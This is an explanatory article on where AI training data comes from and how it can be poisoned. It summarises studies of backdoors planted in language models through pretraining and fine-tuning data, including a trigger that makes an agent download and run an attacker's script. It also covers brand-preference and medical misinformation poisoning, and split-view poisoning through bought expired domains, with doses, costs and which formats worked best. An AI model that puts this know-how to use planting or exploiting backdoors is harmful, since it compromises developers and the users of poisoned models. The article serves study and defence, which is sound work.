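# Where AI training data comes from, and how its sources can be tampered with

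## Where training data comes from and what provenance means

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a language model the examples are mostly text, while other models learn from images, heart rates or bank payments. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses material gathered in bulk. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets to shape how the model behaves. Developers write little of this material themselves and copy most of it from web pages, devices, public records and company databases, where other people can add, change or delete data before the developers copy it. Write access is the ability to add, change or delete data at some point before it reaches a model.

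Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who has handled it and what they changed. Tracing one document and one sensor reading into a model shows how many people and programs such a record would have to cover.

### From a web page to a language model

Suppose a pharmacist posts an article about the safe dose of a common painkiller on a small website. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace such a page into a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models and comes with the data and code behind every stage of their training.

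A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, makes the first copy. Most of the pages for Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The archive omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. Once the crawler has copied the article, the pharmacist can still edit the version on the website but not the copy in the archive.

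Curation turns raw data into a training set by extracting text, filtering it and removing duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues extracted the text of each page in 104 of Common Crawl's releases, the last from the end of 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, further rules to remove pages that were too short, long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language classifier to keep only English. About 38.8 billion documents remained. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages reduced that to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the software kept the one with the latest crawl date. So if somebody republished the pharmacist's article on another site with one figure altered, the altered copy could replace the original.

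Two more classifiers then sorted the pages, one by topic and one by quality. Pages with low quality scores dropped out, while the best could appear in the training set up to seven times. The final pretraining mix contained about six trillion tokens, the units of text a language model reads, often words or parts of words. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens. These pages came from 3.15 billion documents, roughly one in eighty of those that had entered the process.

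Our article may appear again in a stage of 100 billion tokens that the team added between pretraining and post-training. More than a fifth of those tokens came from the better web pages, and over half were synthetic, meaning a model produced them. Some of the synthetic data consisted of questions and answers derived from Wikipedia and Reddit, which can carry over an altered fact even when they keep none of the original wording. Post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. In the finished model, all that remains of the article is its influence on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

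### From a wrist to a health model

A sensor reading loses its original form much earlier. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model that Google pretrained on readings from five million consenting users of Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices. An optical sensor on the wrist picks up the pulse, an algorithm turns the signal into a heart rate once a second, and the system keeps the average for each minute. It discards the raw signal to save battery and storage, so anyone who later doubts a stored heart rate has nothing to check it against.

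Five sensors yield 34 one-minute features, including step counts, skin temperature and time in each stage of sleep. The researchers sampled ten weeks per wearer from the year beginning in September 2024 and removed outliers. They then scaled each feature by subtracting its mean across the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. During pretraining, they hid parts of each day's record and trained the model to fill them in.

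To make predictions about health, the team also needed labelled examples, which came from 13,985 people in three separate studies. The labels included blood tests but also many self-reported diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The team used this second dataset to train small predictors, known as heads, on top of the pretrained model. False data could enter through the device as a heart rate or through a form as a diagnosis. Google had also removed identifying details from the pretraining data and linked it with no other information, which protects the wearers but makes it harder to trace a suspicious week of readings to a particular person.

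### Four kinds of source

The pharmacist's article came from the open web and the heart rate from a connected device. Government databases are a third kind of source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes US patents and published patent applications going back to 1782, documents from the Government Publishing Office, and agency documents from Regulations.gov, a federal platform that also takes public comments. Only the agency can alter the official record in such a database, but outsiders write some of the text, since applicants write their own patent applications and anybody can submit a comment.

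The fourth kind is company data. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the financial company Revolut pretrained a model on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, covering payments, trades, movements through the app and messages to customers. The model supports tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Customers add to its training data by using their accounts. The team kept all outliers because it wanted the data to include everything that occurs in real use. However, it converted each number into a percentile band, so an extremely large payment lands in the same band as a very large one.

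Datasets drawn from the open web also differ in when their content is copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) distinguish datasets that store a snapshot of the content from those that store only a list of addresses. Each user of a list has to download the content themselves, perhaps years after the list's compilers looked at it.

| Kind of source | Who can write to it | When it is copied | Who checks it | What record remains |
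|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone with a website, an account on an openly editable site, or control of a lapsed domain | At each crawl or snapshot; for lists of addresses, at every download | Site owners and volunteer editors, then the developer's automatic filters | The archived page and its crawl date, but seldom a public list of the pages a model used |
| Connected devices | Whoever wears or handles the device; the manufacturer, through its software | Continuously, then for a chosen period (one year for SensorFM) | Software on the device, then the developer's outlier removal | For SensorFM, one-minute summaries without the raw signal or the wearer's identity |
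| Government databases | Agency staff; applicants, companies and citizens who file documents | When a dataset builder takes a copy of the published records | The agency, with a rigour that varies by type of document | The official version, against which anyone can compare a copy |
| Company data | Customers, through ordinary use; staff and internal software | As events happen, then up to a cut-off date | The company alone; PRAGMA's builders applied eligibility rules but no outlier removal | Internal logs, where the company keeps them |

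### Tampering, error and age

Data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority or without leaving a record. Data with integrity can still be false. If the pharmacist wrote down the wrong dose and Common Crawl copied it faithfully, the copy still has integrity.

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Some poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, or wrong about a few chosen cases. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST's example is an image classifier that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a small square of white pixels, and otherwise works normally.

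NIST's glossary adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise ordinary users would set it off and notice. That condition now looks too strict, because the more effective trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) was an ordinary file path in the user's own request. An attacker doesn't have to supply a trigger like that.

Suppose a model gives the wrong dose for the painkiller. Someone may have altered the article to mislead, the pharmacist may have mistyped, or the figure may have been right in 2023, before the official advice changed. The sentence in the training set is the same in all three cases, so you can't tell from the text alone which one happened, but you might be able to from a record of who changed the page and when.

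Honest errors are common at this scale. Ettinger and colleagues dropped every Wikipedia article of 25 words or fewer, partly to catch pages that their software had failed to read properly. Data also often goes stale without any tampering. Their copy of Wikipedia, for example, dates from March 2023, almost two years before the cut-off for their web pages. Ostroukhov and colleagues dealt with stale data by leaving out older events, which may describe products and habits that no longer exist.

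A related problem arises after training, when the data a model receives in use starts to differ from the data it was trained on. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued jointly by the US agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, calls this data drift and gives a rule of thumb for distinguishing it from an attack. Gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. The rule is useful for crude attacks but doesn't help with a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance unchanged until its trigger appears. It can also cause a false alarm when an innocent change is sudden, as in one of the guidance's own examples of drift, where an upstream system switches from miles to kilometres.

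### Why origin matters for security

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. Machine-learning models "learn their decision logic from data", according to the NSA, so an attacker who can change the data can change the logic without breaking into the developer's computers or editing any code. The attacker doesn't need to control much of the data, and later training does not reliably remove the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor came from a small amount of pretraining data and persisted through every stage of post-training.

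Inspecting the finished model is a poor substitute for knowing its sources. Training adjusts the same weights in response to billions of documents and doesn't record which document caused which change. An investigator who has the full training set can at least search it for text that resembles the model's output, which Ettinger and colleagues count among the benefits of releasing everything. A match proves only that the text was in the training set, and it takes more work to show that the text caused the model's behaviour.

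Outside investigators cannot make the search for most models. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documentation of 41 language-model releases against a fixed set of disclosure requirements. For 27 of them, the developer had published the weights but little of the material behind them. Of these, 23 adequately stated the size of the pretraining data, one met the requirement on disclosing public datasets, and none adequately described which subject areas the data covered. Later releases were often vaguer than earlier ones. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but the reports on its successors have no equivalent breakdown. Even a named source can leave the data unclear, since "Common Crawl" could mean any few billion pages out of 300 billion.

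The audit measures what developers publish, so a developer with a low score may still have excellent private records. Those records do little to help a company that builds a product on the developer's model, because the company inherits whatever was in the training data and has to trust the developer's account of it.

### Outsiders and insiders

People with write access differ in which stages of the data's path they can change. An outsider can change only the source. Carlini and colleagues describe such an attacker, who has few resources and modest skill, can alter what appears at a small number of web addresses, and knows nothing about the dataset beyond its published list of addresses. They assume that everyone who maintains, curates or downloads the data is honest. The attacker cannot add an address to the list or rewrite the caption that the list attaches to an image. The change must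 also be in place when someone copies the source, and must then survive curation.

The one-in-eighty figure for Olmo 3 overstates how much of an obstacle curation is to an attacker, because much of that loss came from duplicates, foreign-language pages and spam. If an attacker writes original, fluent English and knows roughly what the filters select for, their page is much more likely to be kept than one picked at random.

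An insider is a person or AI agent whom an organisation has given access to its data or systems, and who may be able to reach the stored copy. An intruder with a stolen staff account has the same access as the member of staff. Filters that have already run offer no protection against either. Someone who can edit the cleaned pool could change the dose in the pharmacist's article directly, or move the article into a higher quality band so that the model trains on it seven times instead of once. The article on the website would still be correct, so checking it would not reveal the tampering. NSA tells organisations to secure data against insiders from the moment they take it in, which requires access controls as well as hashes and signatures that expose a changed file.

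Whether someone is an insider or an outsider depends on which copy of the data is meant. A Revolut customer is an outsider to the company but still writes to its database with every payment. A dataset that passes through several organisations has insiders at each of them. For part of the Common Crawl archive, Ettinger and colleagues started from text that another research project, DCLM, had already extracted. People at the web host, Common Crawl and DCLM could each have had a chance to change the pharmacist's article before it reached the Allen Institute, and none of them would have been an insider there.

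## How much tampered data it takes to change a model

Someone who plants text on the web controls a tiny share of any large training set. Earlier researchers measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, and their work suggested that large models had some protection. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it to reach the same percentage. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 150,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

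### A count instead of a percentage

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

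The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

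Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same 250 documents were enough to affect the 13-billion-parameter model as much as the smallest one. If the effect had depended on the percentage, the larger model would have required about 5,400.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the larger models were somewhat easier to attack. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, published a summary with curves for each model. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four sizes are hard to tell apart. With 250, the smallest model began producing gibberish only about three-quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose about half as far as that of the others. The backdoor appeared in the two largest models after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and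 in the smallest after 150 to 250.

Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it almost never contains the trigger. More of it delays the next poisoned document but doesn't teach the model that the trigger means something else. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model responded after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it had half or double the usual amount of clean text.

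The pattern also held for a different behaviour. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update of its weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor. Documents planted around the web would be scattered across batches, so an attacker would need fewer of them.

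### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is one form of post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

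Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards a maximum of 86%. Dataset size has little effect: under the formula, 80% success requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it would be unwise to apply this one to much larger datasets.

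The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo when it was trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the highest learning rate tested, while 90 were necessary at the lowest. The number needed therefore depends on how the model is trained, and 250 is not a fixed threshold.

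Ordinary tests were a poor way to detect the poison. On one set of easy science questions, the original Llama model scored 95%, a poisoned version 75% and a version fine-tuned without any poison 50%, so a tester who took a drop in score as a sign of tampering would have suspected the unpoisoned version more.

Clean training removed some of these backdoors. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero. They also trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought Pythia's close to zero. But this training directly countered the behaviour the attacker had chosen, which a developer would not normally know. The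 team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive realistic post-training.

### A harmful command that survives post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* does test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers pretrained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The models used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 family and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and from it the models learned to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script the attacker controls. The team then used clean data, and the same three stages of post-training as Olmo 3, to turn each model into an agent that answers requests by writing terminal commands.

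One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path in the user's request. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger. The table shows the share of prompts on which the planted command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts, and the share of all attempts in which it appeared. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

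| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attacker who can reach many users may need only one success, so it makes sense to count the prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts with the rare trigger, compared with 1.8% of individual attempts. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% would have produced the command at least once. The attack must therefore have worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

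A developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they were about as good at writing terminal commands. When the test tasks contained no trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% figure, while the same amount of poisoned data written as imitation conversations demonstrating the link reached only 3.2%. The number of poisoned documents, or their share of the training data, is therefore little help in predicting an attack's success without some knowledge of what the documents contain.

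The amount of tampered data was also far larger than in the gibberish experiment. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. *Agentic Backdoors* also tested just 250 documents, in five runs covering all three sizes, and the planted command never appeared in the finished agents.

These documents were much shorter than those behind the 250-document result, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. They averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. A fairer comparison is with the runs that used 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In those runs, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, and on 0.1% or none in three runs with smaller models. So an amount of tampered text that reliably produced gibberish in a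 newly pretrained model did very little here. The command may be harder to learn than gibberish, or post-training may have removed most of what the models learned.

The same number of documents also produced different results in different models. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs, and repeated runs could differ widely. In the main experiment, the ordinary trigger's success rate in the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. It is not known whether a near-constant number of documents is enough to plant a harmful agent behaviour.

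### Are larger models easier or harder to poison?

In the main runs of *Agentic Backdoors*, every model was trained on the same 100 million poisoned tokens, and the attack was more successful on larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that tuning on clean data removed more of the poison from larger models. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which overlaps with the range of model sizes in *Agentic Backdoors*.

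Graf and colleagues set out to make models favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna without any trigger. For each run, they mixed 40 short question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining data until the pairs made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then showed each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice. A neutral model would do so half the time.

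Poisoning at the 0.1% rate raised that share by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After the team tuned the models on clean safety and chat examples, the smallest kept about 40% of the increase and the largest about 14%.

One possible explanation is the dose. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so at any given percentage the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Converting the percentages into tokens gives a clearer picture:

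| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift before clean tuning | Shift after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

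Before tuning, the size of the shift closely follows the number of poisoned tokens, regardless of their percentage of the data or the size of the model. This is good independent evidence for Souly and colleagues' finding, and extends it to a behaviour that has no trigger. After tuning, this relationship no longer holds. The larger model kept less of the shift than the smaller one at similar doses, and a hundred times more poison made almost no difference to how much remained. So unequal doses don't explain why Graf and colleagues' larger models ended up less affected.

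The three models in *Agentic Backdoors* received equal doses of poison, and all trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Part of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from the smaller models having trained for much longer relative to their size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison depended on how far its training had progressed as well as on its size. Those experiments measured damage to performance on clean text, not backdoors, so the result may not carry over.

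The two findings may not conflict, because they were measured differently. Counting 32 attempts makes the success rates look higher, but the single-attempt rates rise with size too. More importantly, Graf and colleagues measured the preference before and after tuning, so they could see how much the tuning removed. The agents can't be compared this way, because a newly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format in which the tests present the trigger. Their final success rate combines how well a model learned the link in pretraining, how much of it survived tuning and how well the model can write a working command. A larger model could therefore lose a greater fraction of what it learned and still run the planted command more often.

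If there is a real conflict, the most likely cause seems to be the attacker's goal. A preference between brands affects answers to ordinary questions, and clean chat examples train a model on answers of that kind. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the backdoor. The German-switching backdoor fits this account, since it faded quickly under training that targeted the behaviour itself. So does earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, in which backdoors planted during fine-tuning lasted longer in larger models. But this is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways. A proper test would require planting both kinds of behaviour in the same range of models, at the same dose, and giving every model the same post-training.

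### Medical misinformation

Unlike these experiments, a study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, tested medical falsehoods of the kind that could appear in the pharmacist's article. The team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, in the Pile, a widely used open dataset, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which the team generated with AI for five dollars, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

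The researchers measured harm by giving the models adversarial prompts and counting the harmful completions, which rose by 4.8%. The full headline of Tangermann's article says that "the whole thing becomes compromised", which is much stronger than this result supports. Carew, in a digest for physicians, gives the P value as 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. Carew also notes that the study used a single training dataset. The result is decent evidence that a small dose can do some harm, but weak evidence about how much.

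The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, just as the agents did on standard tests. TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor instruction tuning repaired them. Clean tuning did remove most of the brand preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the two teams used different tuning data and measures, so it's hard to say whether false medical claims last longer.

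Alber and colleagues also proposed a filter for the model's answers. It checks claims about medical terms against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful output in a simulation. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The two figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

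With this approach, nobody has to find the poisoned documents, but the filter can check only what its database covers. It would catch the altered painkiller dose only if the database recorded safe doses.

### From small models to frontier models

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their datasets, so the table uses Olmo 3's pretraining mix, about six trillion tokens, for scale. It shows how much poisoned data each experiment used and how much the same percentage would be in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

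| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Share of the data | Same share of six trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | about 10 million |
| Alber and colleagues | 1 million | 0.001% | 60 million |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 100 million | 0.1% | 6 billion |

One person could write enough poison for the gibberish backdoor under either assumption. The choice of assumption matters much more for the terminal command. One assumption requires 100 million tokens, or half a million documents at about 200 tokens each, which a large automated campaign could conceivably produce. The other requires six billion tokens, or 30 million documents, which far fewer attackers could manage.

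The evidence for using the number of tampered documents is strongest for simple behaviours in models that have only been through pretraining. Souly and colleagues held that number fixed while the training data grew more than twentyfold, so a developer would be unwise to assume that another twentyfold increase would make a model safe. Their result is much weaker evidence about a finished product. Anthropic itself cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

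The agent experiment suggests that clean post-training may not undo the effects of tampered data, at least when the dose is high. The researchers also expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. They base this prediction on three small models, and they did not test the extra stage of higher-quality data that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training. The misinformation study is an even weaker basis for extrapolation, because the 4.8% rise was barely significant and came from a single training dataset.

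All these counts refer to documents that reach the model. An outsider has to plant many more, because Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant a web comment would get it into a training set. Curation can also increase the model's exposure to poisoned documents. Pages in Olmo 3's top quality band can appear seven times, so 36 poisoned pages repeated that often would give the model about 250 exposures, although repeated copies may affect it less than different documents would.

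If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, developers also have to judge a filter by how many it misses, rather than by the percentage it removes. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents will still leave 250 if an attacker got 25,000 into the raw data.

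## Web datasets distributed as link lists and snapshots

The experiments in the last section began with the poison already in the training set, as did most earlier research. Few researchers had asked how an outsider would get it there. Someone who puts false pages online and waits for a crawler can only guess whether and when it will copy them. Carlini and colleagues, in a paper released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, found that two common ways of distributing data make this predictable. An attacker can see exactly which addresses a dataset will draw on if it is distributed as a list of links, and can predict roughly when pages will be copied for a snapshot.

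### Lists and copies

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption, usually text that software found next to the image on the original page. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, has more than five billion entries, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage is expensive, and publishing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. In *Questions, answered*, LAION tells people who want their pictures removed that its datasets contain only links and metadata.

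Other datasets come as snapshots, which the publisher makes on a schedule. Wikipedia, the best-known example, forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers complete copies for download, so training sets that include Wikipedia generally start from those copies. The copies supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and 1.5% of the Pile.

An image linked from a list can change before a developer downloads it. A snapshot gives every developer the same content, but it may include an edit that nobody has had time to check.

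### Split-view poisoning

Suppose the pharmacist's website also had a photograph of the painkiller's packet, and a curator added the photograph's address and caption to a list in 2021. The pharmacist then retires and stops paying for the domain name. Once the registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and decide what appears at every address under it. If the new owner puts up a different picture, developers who download the images today get that picture with the old caption, while those who downloaded them in 2021 have the original. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address.

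The buyer of a domain controls the images it hosts but not the list. They don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download made while they own the domain will include their images. They can also read the whole list before spending anything, to look for domains with many images per dollar or captions that suit a particular purpose.

To measure how much of each dataset was for sale, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and an expired domain as buyable if a domain registrar was offering it. They left out names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The image counts in the last column are each dataset's size multiplied by the share an attacker could buy.

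| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
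| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

Old datasets look the most vulnerable by percentage of images, because more of their domains have expired, but the same money would buy an attacker control of far more images in the large recent ones. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

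A dataset can be open to tampering on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out during the study, on 30 August 2022, and the team checked it that day. An attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The curators had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, so some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before they published the list.

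These figures cover only expired domains. An attacker could also hack a website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the developer. The study did not estimate how many more images these attacks would expose.

### Who still downloads the lists

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people are still downloading the images on the list. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests that arrived from August 2022. Their server answered each image request with an error message, so nobody received altered data.

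The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The team counted a full download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images the team controlled in a dataset, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for that dataset. By this measure, LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month and CC-3M at least 29. The paper reports more than 800 vulnerable downloads in total, but it gives the monitoring period as six months in one place and twelve in another.

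The true number is probably higher. The rule misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or used only part of a list. Few people download a billion-image dataset in full, and many use a smaller selection such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images almost all come from LAION-2B-en and so depend on the same domains.

### What 1,000 swapped images did to a model

The team then tested whether an attacker who controls the images but not the captions could change a model. They used a CLIP model, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers. Training brings each image's numbers closer to those of its caption. To classify a new image, the model picks the label whose numbers are closest to the image's.

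For each of ten labels, such as "apple", the team found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each label's 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels would have cost no more than $1,000. After training on the altered data, the model gave six of the ten pictures their planted labels.

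They also placed ten harmless pictures under captions that the LAION-400M index marked as unsafe, again with 1,000 copies of each. The safety filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion then wrongly flagged about 90% of them.

Both results come from a single trained model and ten pictures per test, so the percentages are rough. The effect was also narrow, since the model learned to call one particular picture an apple, and the test did not show that it became worse at recognising apples in general. Each set consisted of 1,000 copies of the same image, so a developer who removed duplicates after downloading might have eliminated nearly all of them. An attacker could respond by making each copy slightly different, but the experiment did not test whether that would get past duplicate removal. Earlier work on poisoning such models had assumed that attackers control the captions,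 and the experiment does establish that they don't need to.

### The search for a real attack

For years, anyone could have carried out this attack, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

For CC-3M they had the original images, and they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Comparing images by visual similarity turned up one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing the files exactly turned up two more, but in both cases the owner had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images.

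LAION-400M was harder to search for malicious changes because so many of its images had changed for harmless reasons. The team found that 175 million images, more than 40% of the list, had changed between November 2021 and April 2022. By August the number had risen to 183 million. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

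This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked LAION-400M on a large scale by August 2022, but much weaker evidence that nobody had attacked it on a small scale. About 4.2 million domains hosted at least one altered image, and the team could inspect only a tiny fraction of them, so it could easily have missed a thousand swapped images on a handful of domains.

### Are the lists safer now?

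The conference's reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, objected that split-view poisoning works only when a dataset lacks standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Three more were released without the checks after the first version of the paper came out. The reply is convincing about the risk in 2023, since the checks give no protection when they aren't used. But the objection also means that the risk could shrink quickly if maintainers and developers adopted them.

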